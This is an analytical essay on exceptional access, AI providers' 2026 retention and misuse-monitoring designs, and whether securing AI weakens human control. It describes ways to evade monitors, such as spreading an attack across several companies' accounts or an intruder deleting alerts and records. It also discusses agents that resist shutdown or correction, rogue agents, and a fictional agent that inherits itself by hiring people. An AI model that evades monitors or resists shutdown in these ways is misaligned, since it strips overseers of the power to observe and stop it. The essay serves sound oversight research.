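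Levy and Robinson (2022) defended device scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, writing that they had found no reason why it could not be done safely in many situations. To stop one government from adding to the list of material to scan for, they suggested that several child protection groups should have to agree on its contents, and that users should get cryptographic assurance that their phones have the agreed list. Apple had similarly planned to use only fingerprints that appeared in the databases of organisations in at least two countries.

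This protects well against secret additions to the list, but not against a parliament that openly passes a law requiring a different one, or against criminals who test their images in private. Levy and Robinson are probably right that a scanner can be safe against hackers, but engineers cannot guarantee that future governments will keep it limited to child abuse images.

### When a court orders the access

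Outsiders sometimes get the data without breaking into a system. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, feared that the company was deleting conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. Under the order it had to keep them indefinitely, even if users had deleted them for privacy. The order covered the free and paid consumer versions, the Team version for small businesses, and API access. It did not cover the Enterprise and education versions or API customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, except for certain accounts that the publishers had singled out. The company still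 had to keep what it had already saved.

The publishers also asked to read a sample of 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, then argued that it should hand over only the ones a search showed to be relevant. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Stein reasoned that ChatGPT's users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls the police have secretly recorded.

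The 20 million conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, so they came from OpenAI's ordinary records rather than from chats kept only because of the preservation order. Court rules restrict who may read them, and removing names gives users further protection. But people also tell chatbots other details that identify them. If anonymization failed for one conversation in 1,000, it would expose 20,000 conversations.

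A bank can rely on a provider's promise to delete data only until a court orders the provider to keep it. Zero retention has an advantage over even the best-guarded archive because records that no longer exist cannot be handed over under a later order, although a court might still order the provider to start keeping records.

The European Court of Human Rights limited what governments may demand from messaging services in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a case brought by a Telegram user and decided on 13 February 2024. Russian law required such services to store the content of all messages for six months and records of who contacted whom for a year, and to help the security services decrypt messages. In 2017, the security service demanded the means to decrypt the chats of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it couldn't do this for end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening the encryption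 for everyone.

The court accepted that reasoning and unanimously found a violation of the right to private life. It objected to the blanket storage and to the security services' direct access to it. It also held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing providers to weaken protection for all users. The court did not rule out other methods, such as examining a suspect's seized phone. The judgment became final in May 2024, but Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022 and is unlikely to comply. In practice, the judgment matters for the remaining member states, whose courts take such judgments into account.

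One of those states, the United Kingdom, has been in a dispute with Apple over similar access. In January 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into cloud data that customers anywhere in the world had protected with Advanced Data Protection, an option under which only the user holds the encryption keys. The Washington Post revealed the order in February. Apple said it would never build a back door, and withdrew the option from the UK.

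In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. According to the Financial Times, the British government issued a new order the following month, limited to British users' backups. Apple still wasn't offering the option in the UK at the end of 2025. The government neither confirms nor denies such orders, so the public knows about the dispute mainly from leaks and from the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints, which refused to keep the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret.

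British users have lost protection even though Apple refused to build what the government asked for. Without the option, Apple holds the keys to most of their backups and can open them under a warrant. Anyone who broke into Apple's key store could open them too. A narrower order affects fewer people, but it doesn't remove the difficulty in *Podchasov*, because every British user would have weaker encryption so that the government could access a few suspects' data.

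### What a list of failures leaves out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the number of monitoring systems that have run for years without abuse, possibly thousands, is unknown. Exceptional access that works as intended rarely makes the news. Microsoft, for example, stores recovery keys for many computers that use its BitLocker disk encryption, and Schneier (2026) reports that the company unlocks data for the FBI under court orders about 20 times a year.

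The number of failures is also uncertain. The Athens intruders might have listened for years if their update had not interfered with text messages. If only one abuse in ten is discovered, three known cases would mean about 30 in total, but nobody can estimate that proportion from the known cases alone.

The harm that monitoring prevented is harder still to count. Blaze cites official US figures for 2010, when investigators met encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. This suggests the police managed well without Clipper. But the figures cover only wiretaps that went ahead, and they predate the spread of end-to-end encrypted messaging to billions of phones. They also don't show how many crimes the other 3,188 wiretaps helped to stop.

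Regulators could fill some of these gaps by requiring every operator of an access system to report how often authorised people used it, how often independent auditors examined it, and what misuse the auditors found. Reports of clean audits would be as useful as reports of abuse, but companies now have little reason to publish either.

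## How AI providers changed their data retention rules in 2026

Regulated companies signed zero-retention agreements with AI providers partly because records that nobody kept can't be subpoenaed or stolen. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering these agreements for its strongest models. By the end of November it was offering them again, but with the customer required to keep the records. OpenAI had announced a similar design in the meantime.

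### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses for two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for 30 days. Both share the same underlying model, but Mythos is for a small group of approved partners, while Fable is open to all customers and has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The rule applies to any model that Anthropic designates as "covered". Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six, after the company added version 5.1 of both models on 31 August and version 5.2 on 9 November.

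Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept records of what they sent. The rule affected organisations with zero-retention agreements. They could turn on retention for a single workspace (a section of an account with its own settings) and use the new models only there. Their other workspaces kept zero retention, and Anthropic didn't apply the change to earlier requests. For example, a bank could use Fable for software testing and an older model for legal papers.

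Customers who rent Claude through a cloud company had to change their settings there. On Bedrock, the AI model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), zero retention became incompatible with Fable. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock blocks requests to a model that requires retention if the customer has chosen zero retention. This protects a bank, for example, if an employee tries the new model without permission, but only while the bank's general setting rules out retention.

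Some customers may have loosened that setting for models they soon lost. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had enabled data sharing for a whole account to restore zero retention, since the models they had enabled it for were gone. Fable later returned to Bedrock. Under the current terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores and processes the retained data itself and doesn't share them with the model's developer, although the setting's name, "provider_data_share", suggests that prompts would go to Anthropic.

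Anthropic argued that it had to store data for "a meaningful period of time" to connect related requests, but as Help Net Security pointed out, it never argued that the period had to be 30 days. A patient attacker can get around any fixed limit. Under a 30-day limit, for example, two revealing requests sent 31 days apart are never stored at the same time. A 90-day limit would catch more such attackers but would triple the amount of innocent work in storage. Anthropic may have chosen 30 days because the figure was familiar. OpenAI also keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default for customers who use its API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches its models.

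### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's revision

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In a report quoted by Metz, it acknowledged that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Customers complained on social media. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, they remained unhappy even after Anthropic exempted its latest Opus model.

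OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across related requests without showing the content to its staff. OpenAI said the system would let it keep offering zero retention, and contrasted it with recent models whose providers required customers to let them keep sensitive content. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, thought the two companies disagreed about how much raw content an investigation needs. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the provider to keep only the alert.

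That disagreement lasted less than two weeks. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also leaves the content with the customer. OpenAI's preview may have affected the timing, but it can't have inspired the design, because Anthropic had already spent months working on it with the banks. More than 100 customers contributed, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important.

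EFS wasn't ready in September, so until it was, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ordinary zero retention, the arrangement it had judged inadequate in June. It limited the risk by choosing the customers and restricting most of them to internal business applications. But Anthropic had argued for keeping records partly because thieves could steal a legitimate company's credentials, and that could happen to any of these customers. Anthropic evidently decided that a few months of weaker detection was better than losing their business or making them wait.

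On Bedrock, AWS grants zero retention under the interim arrangement until 31 December 2026, after which it will keep all traffic to these models for up to 30 days. EFS entered public beta on 23 November. As of 4 December, Anthropic's terms generally exclude the six covered models from "Legacy ZDR" but allow them under "EFS ZDR".

The new name can mislead, because "zero" refers only to what the provider keeps. Under the old arrangement, a bank that kept no logs of its own could be sure that no transcript existed after the model answered. EFS requires a copy to exist for 30 days, and someone suing the bank could ask a court for it, much as the newspapers obtained ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI.

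### One request under each design

When an analyst at the bank asks a model to look for weaknesses in the bank's payment software, the June rule has Anthropic store the request and the answer, and automated systems check them for signs of harm. If a system flags the conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it. Otherwise Anthropic deletes it after 30 days. The bank can add its own encryption key and receive a log of any access by Anthropic's staff, but the records stay with Anthropic (or with the cloud company, on Bedrock and Google Cloud).

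Under EFS, classifiers still check the request as it arrives. Once the model has answered, the provider's systems write an encrypted record to the bank's cloud storage and delete their temporary copy. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the record can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and the response. Monitoring software later reads it together with other records from a rolling window, whose length Anthropic didn't disclose in September. Metz describes "occasional 15-minute scans", which leaves it unclear how often the scans happen and whether each one takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic.

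If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the alert contains harm categories, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The bank's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which receives its own alert but not the transcript text. On Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and Pogorelec reports that all the data stays inside that company's systems.

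OpenAI offers two versions of Private Safety Processing. In the zero-retention version, the bank must set up storage that it controls. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns in the stored requests. The bank receives any resulting alert in full, and OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. The other version, Private Retention, was formerly called "Eyes Off". After giving particular customers written notice, OpenAI can impose this version on them by making a model ineligible for zero retention. It then keeps their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and bars its staff from reading the logs unless the law requires it.

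OpenAI has a third arrangement for serious suspicions, Safety Retention, which allows its staff to read what the classifiers flag. In all five designs, the provider can suspend the customer regardless of who holds the records.

| | Anthropic: 30-day rule | Anthropic: EFS | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI: Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
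| Where the content is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud account | In storage the customer controls | With OpenAI | With OpenAI, if flagged |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless the customer adds a key | The customer | The customer | Not in the general terms | Not in the general terms |
| What reads the content | Automated systems, then staff after a flag | Automated monitor | Automated monitor | Automated monitor; staff only if the law requires it | Classifiers, then staff |
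| How often | Not in the general terms | "Occasional" scans | Not in the general terms | Not in the general terms | Not in the general terms |
| What Anthropic or OpenAI staff can see | Flagged conversations | An alert and metadata | Category and severity | Category and severity | Flagged conversations |
| Who reviews an alert | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff | OpenAI's staff |

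In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option to store content on its own infrastructure under keys that the customer controls, with no copy for its staff. The current terms for Private Retention mention encryption but don't specify who holds the keys. If OpenAI does, only an internal rule keeps its staff from reading the logs. A customer moved to Private Retention should ask who holds the keys before sending anything sensitive.

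Keeping the records in customers' own accounts could increase the average loss from breaches but make the worst loss much less likely. Suppose 1,000 companies use a covered model. If the provider keeps everyone's records and has a 0.5% chance of a serious breach each year, the expected loss is five companies' records a year, and a breach exposes all 1,000 at once. If each company keeps its own records and has a 1% chance, the expected loss is ten companies' records a year, but a breach of all 1,000 becomes very unlikely. A large bank would probably benefit from keeping its own records, because it already stores data at least as sensitive in the same cloud account and protects it accordingly.

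Separate storage can also hide an attack that uses several companies' accounts. A thief with stolen keys from ten companies could send a tenth of an operation through each, and a monitor that reads one company's storage at a time would see only one fragment in each. Anthropic could compare alerts across companies, but only if the fragments were suspicious enough to trigger them. Combining the records themselves would require each company's data to leave the environment that the company controls.

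### How software reads data under the customer's key

Both companies promise that automated systems can analyse records their staff can't read. Their general terms leave the technical explanation to other documents. OpenAI had not published the details when it previewed the system, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, but its terms now refer customers to a technical white paper and a setup guide. In July, before EFS existed, Anthropic referred customers to a white paper on how it secures retained data.

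The software almost certainly decrypts the records before reading them, because running a language model on encrypted text is still far too slow. Cloud companies have a standard way to do this with a key that belongs to the customer. For each record, the software picks a fresh data key k and encrypts the transcript with it. It then asks the bank's key service to encrypt k with the bank's master key K, stores both results,

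c = E_k(transcript) and w = E_K(k),

and erases k. To scan the record later, the software sends w to the key service. The service checks the bank's access rules, logs the request, decrypts w and returns k, and the software uses k to read the transcript. K itself never leaves the key service.

The bank's key lets it see when the provider's software requests access to the text, and cut off that access. Until the bank does so, the software can still read the text. If the log shows 3,000 requests on a day when the bank expected 100, the bank can investigate. The log can't show what the software did with a transcript after decrypting it.

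Cutting off access also takes time. OpenAI describes a system of this type for ChatGPT workspaces, a separate product. The system holds the data keys in memory and checks them against the customer's key service every hour, so a withdrawn key can keep working for up to an hour.

Exame reports that EFS also stores the records in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. Anthropic calls these records "Sealed Safety Data". The simplest design that fits this description would encrypt each record twice, once under a key that only the monitoring software can use and once under the bank's, so that neither side could open the archive alone. The seal is probably meant to hide the model's reasoning, which a competitor could use to copy Claude's abilities. It would also protect the bank, because an intruder who copied the archive couldn't read it.

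The seal makes review harder, though. The bank's team receives the identifier of a suspicious transcript and has to find the readable text elsewhere, perhaps in the bank's own log of requests. A bank that doesn't keep such a log might not be able to investigate the alert.

The design of the scanning system keeps the provider's employees from reading the text during a scan. An internal policy might deny them permission to log in, or the scan might run in a secure enclave that releases keys only to approved code. Tetali favours the enclave, but customers can confirm its use only by checking its attestation.

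### Exceptions to zero retention

OpenAI makes an exception for suspected child sexual abuse images because US law requires AI companies to report such material. A classifier scans images and files as customers submit them, and a person looks at the images it flags. The classifier will sometimes be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one image in 10,000 and a hospital submitted a million medical photographs, OpenAI would keep about 100 of them and human reviewers would see them.

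Anthropic's exception for flagged content is broader. Even under zero retention, it may keep data that the law requires it to keep or that its automated safety systems have flagged, the latter for up to two years. Anthropic doesn't limit this to the older form of zero retention. Yet according to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy of EFS content once it has reached the customer's storage. Both statements could be true if a classifier flags a request on arrival and saves a copy before the transfer. A bank's lawyers should ask whether that happens, because this determines whether Anthropic could ever hold the bank's most sensitive conversations.

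Many features also fall outside zero retention because they must store data to work. At both companies these include uploaded files, batches of requests for later processing, and agents that the provider hosts. Anthropic warns customers with either kind of zero retention not to rely on its systems to block such features, so a programmer who uploads a file may take the bank's data outside the agreement without seeing an error message. For customers under the US health privacy law HIPAA, Anthropic blocks ineligible features, with a few exceptions. It could presumably offer banks the same protection.

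None of this is available to people with personal accounts. OpenAI never offered zero retention on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, and Private Safety Processing doesn't change that. Anthropic likewise keeps prompts and responses from its Free, Pro and Max plans. Companies with lawyers and large contracts have obtained better terms than individuals, though individuals' conversations may be just as private.

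### What the rules cost customers

Anthropic predicted that the June rule could hurt its business and changed it within three months, which is the best evidence that the rule did hurt it. No published figure shows how much revenue the company lost or how many customers stayed away. The companies quoted in its September announcement helped to design the replacement, so their statements are little evidence about customers who gave up or never complained, but they do show what kind of work was at stake. One firm said the new safeguards would let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it otherwise couldn't. Snowflake, a data company, had promised its customers confidentiality, so it had to find a model provider whose terms allowed it to keep that promise.

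EFS replaces some of these costs with others. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and transfer the records. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its strongest models, told Metz that these fees would be "immaterial", and he is probably right. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, even 40 terabytes of transcripts would cost about $800 a month to store.

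Staff are likely to cost far more. If the monitor raised 20 alerts a day and each took half an hour to check, the customer would need ten hours of skilled work every day. A small company could end up with strict privacy terms but nobody to read the alerts.

Customers also lose some functions. Under EFS, they can't submit new batches to Anthropic's batch service or run its hosted agents. A customer that uses its own encryption key with a covered model also loses structured outputs, a feature that forces the model's answers into a fixed format that other software can process. Hosted agents are among the products that most need monitoring, so it's awkward that the new monitoring system doesn't yet support them.

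A customer that finds these rules too burdensome can use an older Claude model with ordinary zero retention, move to another provider, or run an open model on its own machines, where no provider monitors its use. Running an open model would weaken detection, because the provider checks each request as it arrives even under ordinary zero retention. If a strict rule drove many customers to open models, monitoring would cover less of the world's AI use than under a looser rule.

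### When the customer is the suspect

Suppose customers review 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are false alarms, 90 concern stolen keys and 10 concern customers who are themselves carrying out attacks. Honest customers clear all the false alarms, recognise 81 of the thefts and mistakenly clear the other nine. The ten attackers report that their work is harmless. The provider then has 919 reassuring replies, of which ten, or 1.1%, come from attackers. Attackers accounted for 1% of the alerts before any review, so the replies barely help the provider identify hostile customers, although they do reveal most of the thefts.

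Anthropic relies partly on choosing its customers and partly on keeping the power to act. EFS is open only to eligible organisations. Anthropic receives an alert whatever the customer does with its copy, and Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply. Anthropic also limited interim zero retention mainly to companies' internal work, which makes it harder for a platform to resell unmonitored access, as the life-science platform in its September threat report had done. Companies with products built on Claude can extend the arrangement to their own business customers only on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement altogether in response to misuse.

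These measures let Anthropic stop a suspicious customer, but they don't help it decide whether the suspicion is correct. It would have to judge from harm categories, metadata and the customer's explanation. A customer with many severe alerts and an excuse for each would eventually look suspicious, but so would an honest company whose business is testing other companies' security.

OpenAI has a more direct answer in Safety Retention. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for a model from a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep the content its classifiers flag and have staff read it. This gives OpenAI the independent evidence that customer review lacks. It also limits OpenAI's August promise that staff would not get access to content even when the system flagged it, because OpenAI decides which customers the promise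 still covers.

OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before applying Safety Retention. This protects honest customers from secret surveillance, but it also warns attackers, who can stop or move the work to another provider. Safety Retention is therefore more useful for ending an attack than for investigating one, unless the attacker is careless or OpenAI can still obtain the earlier records.

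The harm an intruder can do inside an honest company depends on what the intruder controls. A thief with only a stolen API key can send requests but can't see the alerts, so the security team can investigate without the thief's knowledge. A thief with administrator rights over the company's cloud account might be able to read the Safety Cases, mark them as resolved, delete the stored records or withdraw the encryption key. The provider would still have its own alert, and its scans would start to fail, which would also warn it, but the evidence might be gone.

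The company can make this harder by keeping the records in a separate cloud account with different administrators and using a storage setting that prevents anyone from deleting a file for 30 days. It also helps if the provider has an emergency contact outside the affected systems, so that its warning about an intruder doesn't go to an inbox the intruder is reading.

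## The argument that securing AI can make it harder to control

Security measures mostly work by restricting who can see, change or interrupt a system, but people who oversee an AI system need to be able to do all three. For example, the bank can withdraw its encryption key to stop the provider from snooping on its data, but an intruder could use the same power to stop the monitor from seeing that data.

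No published work seems to set out the resulting argument in full. It can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People control an AI system only if they can observe it, correct it and stop it.
2. Security measures restrict who can observe, change or interrupt a system.
3. Some of these restrictions also bind the people responsible for overseeing the system.
4. Therefore, some security measures reduce control over AI.

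The first premise is a definition, and the second describes most security work fairly well. The dispute is over the third. A password on the shutdown page keeps strangers out and delays the overseer by a few seconds, which is enough to refute a stronger version of the argument, that every gain in security reduces control.

### Where the argument comes from

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly that people can't fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a method that handled it would handle easier cases too. He borrows this worst-case approach from fields such as cryptography.

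On this view, control fails because the system is so intelligent. Security is part of the field's goal, which Yampolskiy describes as making intelligent systems "Secure from tampering and Safe for all stakeholders involved". The phrase doesn't specify who counts as a tamperer. If everyone does, nobody can correct the system's mistakes.

Yampolskiy quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who warned against declaring the problem impossible too soon. Such a claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy agrees that the problem deserves detailed study first, but concludes that it has no solution. Even if he is right, little follows about ordinary systems, because failure in the hardest case doesn't imply failure in easier ones. Yampolskiy grants that people can fully control a simple program that plays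 tic-tac-toe, and he leaves average cases to later work.

Hu and Rong (2026) give the strongest statement of the argument that securing AI can make it harder to control. Their paper, *Sovereign Agents*, studies AI agents that run in secure enclaves and on blockchains, shared ledgers maintained by thousands of independent computers. They use "infrastructural hardness" to mean how strongly the underlying technology resists intervention, termination or collapse. Hardness increases when many separate machines run a program, when the agent alone holds the keys to its money, and when nobody can change the code after its release. Designers choose these properties to protect privacy and resist censorship, but Hu and Rong argue that the properties conflict with the "observability and controllability" that accountability requires.

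How hard an AI agent is to stop does not depend on its intelligence. A very capable agent on an ordinary cloud service is easy to stop, because the cloud company can switch it off, while a simple program on a blockchain may be almost unstoppable. But Hu and Rong's examples come from people who set out to exclude every administrator. A bank's security team has no such aim, so showing that ordinary security also makes AI hard to stop requires a separate argument.

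### Observability and controllability

The terms "observable" and "controllable" come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with controlling systems such as aircraft and boilers. A system is observable if someone who knows its inputs and outputs over some period can work out its internal state. It is controllable if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time.

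Suppose an agent's state consists of two numbers. The first, x, is the difference between its visible workload and the intended level. The second, z, is the same difference for computing power that it uses out of sight. Each hour the overseer chooses an input u and sees an output y:

x′ = 0.5x + u

z′ = 1.1z + u

y = x

The primes mark the next hour's values. Because z never affects the output, directly or through x, the system isn't observable. If x starts at 0 and the overseer does nothing, y stays at 0 whether z started at 0 or at 10. If z started at 10, it grows to 11 after one hour, 12.1 after two, and nearly 100 after a day.

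The system is still controllable. An input of −20.17 followed by one of 10.08 would bring z from 10 to 0 in two hours and leave x at 0. But an overseer who can't see z has no reason to choose those inputs, and if z had been 0 all along, the same inputs would push it to −12.1. If u were deleted from the second equation instead, even an overseer who could see z would be unable to change it. Confidentiality can make a system unobservable in this sense, and integrity protection can make it uncontrollable.

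Shulman and Meyer (2019), in *Is Privacy Controllable?*, tried a similar analogy, treating a person as the controller of their own disclosures. They found that it holds only loosely, because feedback arrives late, effects aren't proportional to actions, and people change over time. The same problems apply to AI agents. Engineers also usually know the equations that describe their system, but nobody knows them for a large language model. And unlike a boiler, an AI agent may try to hide its state from whoever is monitoring it.

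In another respect, control theory's standard is stricter than an overseer needs. Overseers rarely need to be able to steer an agent into any state they choose, and often only need to turn it off. A power switch sets x and z to zero whatever their values were, so it works even if the overseer can't see z, provided the overseer has some reason to use it.

### Secrecy and missing evidence

Phala Network pays independent operators to run other people's programs in enclaves on their machines. The operators can't see what they are running, so a regulator who asked one for an agent's internal records would get nothing useful. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes this from the usual complaint that AI models are black boxes. Investigators can in principle observe an ordinary model's workings, even if they struggle to interpret them, but they can't observe anything inside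 an enclave.

Some evidence of what these agents do remains visible outside the enclave. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed a small group of people who build or study such agents, recruited mostly through personal contacts. One interviewee highly valued the public ledger because anyone can use it to check whether an agent's votes and payments match what it was supposed to do. Outsiders may therefore see more of such an agent's transactions than of a bank's.

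The ledger doesn't record why the agent made a payment, though. Another interviewee said attackers flooded an agent's social media feed with messages about a token until the agent believed it owned the token. An observer might notice odd behaviour afterwards, but would have to read the agent's memory to find the false belief, and an enclave can prevent that.

Zero retention has a milder form of this effect, because the provider has less evidence but can still suspend an account. Confidentiality by itself therefore doesn't remove overseers' power to stop a system, but it makes them slower to use that power and more likely to stop the wrong system.

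### Programs that nobody can correct

Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 on Phala's enclaves, is the usual example of AI agents with no administrator. Its agents hold their own cryptocurrency, issue tokens to pay for their computing, and create successor agents. According to *Sovereign Agents*, even the original developers can't terminate an agent or obtain its keys.

One of the people involved gave Hu and colleagues a different account, saying the team had added a kill switch that makes the server stop running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. The two accounts are compatible only if the switch follows that rule alone and no person can trigger it. Such a switch would stop agents that lose money, but not an agent that made money by fraud.

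Stopping an agent is also a crude remedy for a small fault. If an ordinary agent's memory wrongly recorded that it owned someone else's token, its operator could delete the entry and restart the agent. Integrity protection would block this repair along with sabotage, because both change stored data without the program's permission, unless a rule specifies who may make changes. Commercial enclave services have such a rule, usually that the provider signs updates, so their overseers can still correct mistakes. If there is no update rule, or the only signer has lost the key, correction is impossible.

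Overseers need to settle this before launch. One interviewee said it was very difficult to have a kill switch inside an enclave, though Hu and colleagues add that this applies when nobody deliberately built one in. Another said that most current agents would collapse if cut off from their data feeds or from other companies' software. The machine's owner can also unplug it. Integrity protection can therefore prevent people from repairing an agent while leaving them several ways to shut it down.

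### Surviving shutdown

Engineers keep a service available by running copies in several places, so that it survives the loss of any one. The same copies keep it running after someone deliberately shuts one down. Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides who paid whom, is an extreme example, although it involves no AI. In 2024, a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept running. Sanctions sharply reduced its use, because companies that handle cryptocurrency complied with them, but did not remove the code. Hu and Rong call this an "incapacitation gap", meaning that the authorities can find the responsible person but that person can't change the system.

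A program on a blockchain can still be stopped if enough people cooperate. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, mention that halting one rogue program on Ethereum in 2016 took a disputed change to the entire network. A regulator could hardly obtain such a change for every harmful agent.

An AI agent that could pay for its own computing and move between providers would be similarly hard to stop. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers this a near-term possibility, though in April 2026 it found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. Agents have become much more capable since then. In the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, the agents didn't copy their weights or look for other computers to run on, so Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* calls them rogue but not sovereign.

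A bank with backup data centres is in a better position because it owns every copy and can shut them all down, but it may be unwilling to. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes people who know they should take an AI system offline but refuse because they depend on it for income or essential services, or have staked their reputations on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes organisations that keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to operate without it.

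Suppose the bank's AI checks 50,000 payments a day for fraud, and the remaining staff can check 2,000. A one-day shutdown would leave 48,000 payments waiting, and managers would be under great pressure to turn the system back on before anyone understood the fault. High availability makes the problem worse over time, because few companies pay to maintain an alternative to a system that never fails. The bank could switch the AI off for a few hours each quarter to keep the manual process working, but payments would be slower on those days.

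### Defence at machine speed

Some attacks move too fast for a person to approve each response. *Governable AI* (2025) points out that people need at least 100 milliseconds to begin a physical action, while a processor core can execute billions of instructions a second. The paper proposes a security system that resists tampering, cannot be bypassed by any AI, and works without real-time human intervention.

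If the defender is an AI agent, it needs permission in advance to block accounts, isolate machines and cancel credentials. Those permissions would also let it lock out its overseers, by mistake or because an attacker had misled it. If the defender also resists tampering, the overseers might struggle to undo the lockout.

Not every attack needs such a fast response. Even the fast ShinyHunters intrusion lasted about three hours, long enough to telephone an engineer. But competition may push companies and states to automate even where people can respond in time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that rivals may be tempted to seek an advantage by interrupting their AI systems less and spending less on automated supervision.

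Automated defence threatens control mainly when its powers are broad and long-lasting, so narrower permissions would remove much of the danger. For example, an automated defender could be allowed to isolate a machine for ten minutes, but need a person's approval to extend that, and have no access to the overseers' accounts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also argues that people can keep control without approving every action, through limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested procedures.

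### The override key

The main reply to the whole argument is that security distinguishes authorised people from unauthorised ones. If overseers hold a working override key, a credential that lets them inspect, change or stop a protected system, the restrictions apply only to other people.

When the unauthorised party is the AI itself, better security gives people more control. Ordinary access rules assume that an accountable person starts every program, so approving the person also approves the program. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for AI agents, whose aims can differ from those of the honest person who launched them. The paper therefore proposes limits built into hardware, which no software can bypass or modify. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise presents security measures outside the model as a way to reinforce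 human control over agents.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a design in which an agent can plan freely but cannot itself carry out certain high-risk actions, such as releasing software or prescribing a drug. Each of these actions requires evidence from several independent sources, cryptographically tied to what the agent has declared it will do. A fixed policy checks the evidence, and a tamper-evident log records the decision. To let a bank's agent change the payment software, for example, the policy might require a testing system to confirm the results and an engineer to confirm a review. A stricter policy gives people more chances to refuse. Salfeld-Nebgen's proof of concept shows that the design can work, but its resistance to a serious attack is less certain.

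Even Hu and Rong accept much of this reply. They write that treating every possible intervention as a vulnerability reflects "a particular set of design choices, not a technical necessity".

An obvious weakness of the reply is that anyone who steals the override key gets the overseers' powers, as critics of exceptional access pointed out long ago. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees wanted ownership of agents to be revocable, but worried that this would invite hacking.

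Hu and Fangting explore the problem in a fictional technical standard dated 2035. It requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir, who takes over when the owner dies. Attackers then forge proof of an owner's death to steal the agents. The defenders respond by requiring several independent witnesses, a waiting period, and a chance for the supposedly dead owner to object. These measures work, but they also give a verified human identity more power, which makes a fake one more valuable. An agent eventually inherits itself by hiring people to pass the identity checks.

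Hu and Fangting conclude that this contest never stabilizes. Their story is a good warning against treating identity checks as a complete solution, but it's weak evidence that override keys are hopeless, because they played both sides with the help of language models and didn't assign a cost to any move. If each new check makes an attack ten times as expensive and the prize only twice as valuable, defenders gain from every round.

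### Splitting the key

A common way to protect an override key is to divide it among several people. One method hides the key in a polynomial. Suppose the key is 42, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 97. The system picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7, and forms

f(i) = 42 + 5i + 7i².

Five holders receive f(1) to f(5), which are 54, 80, 23, 77 and 48. Any three of these values determine the polynomial and therefore the key. The first three holders, for example, compute 3 × 54 − 3 × 80 + 23 = −55, which equals 42 in this arithmetic. Any two holders together learn nothing about the key.

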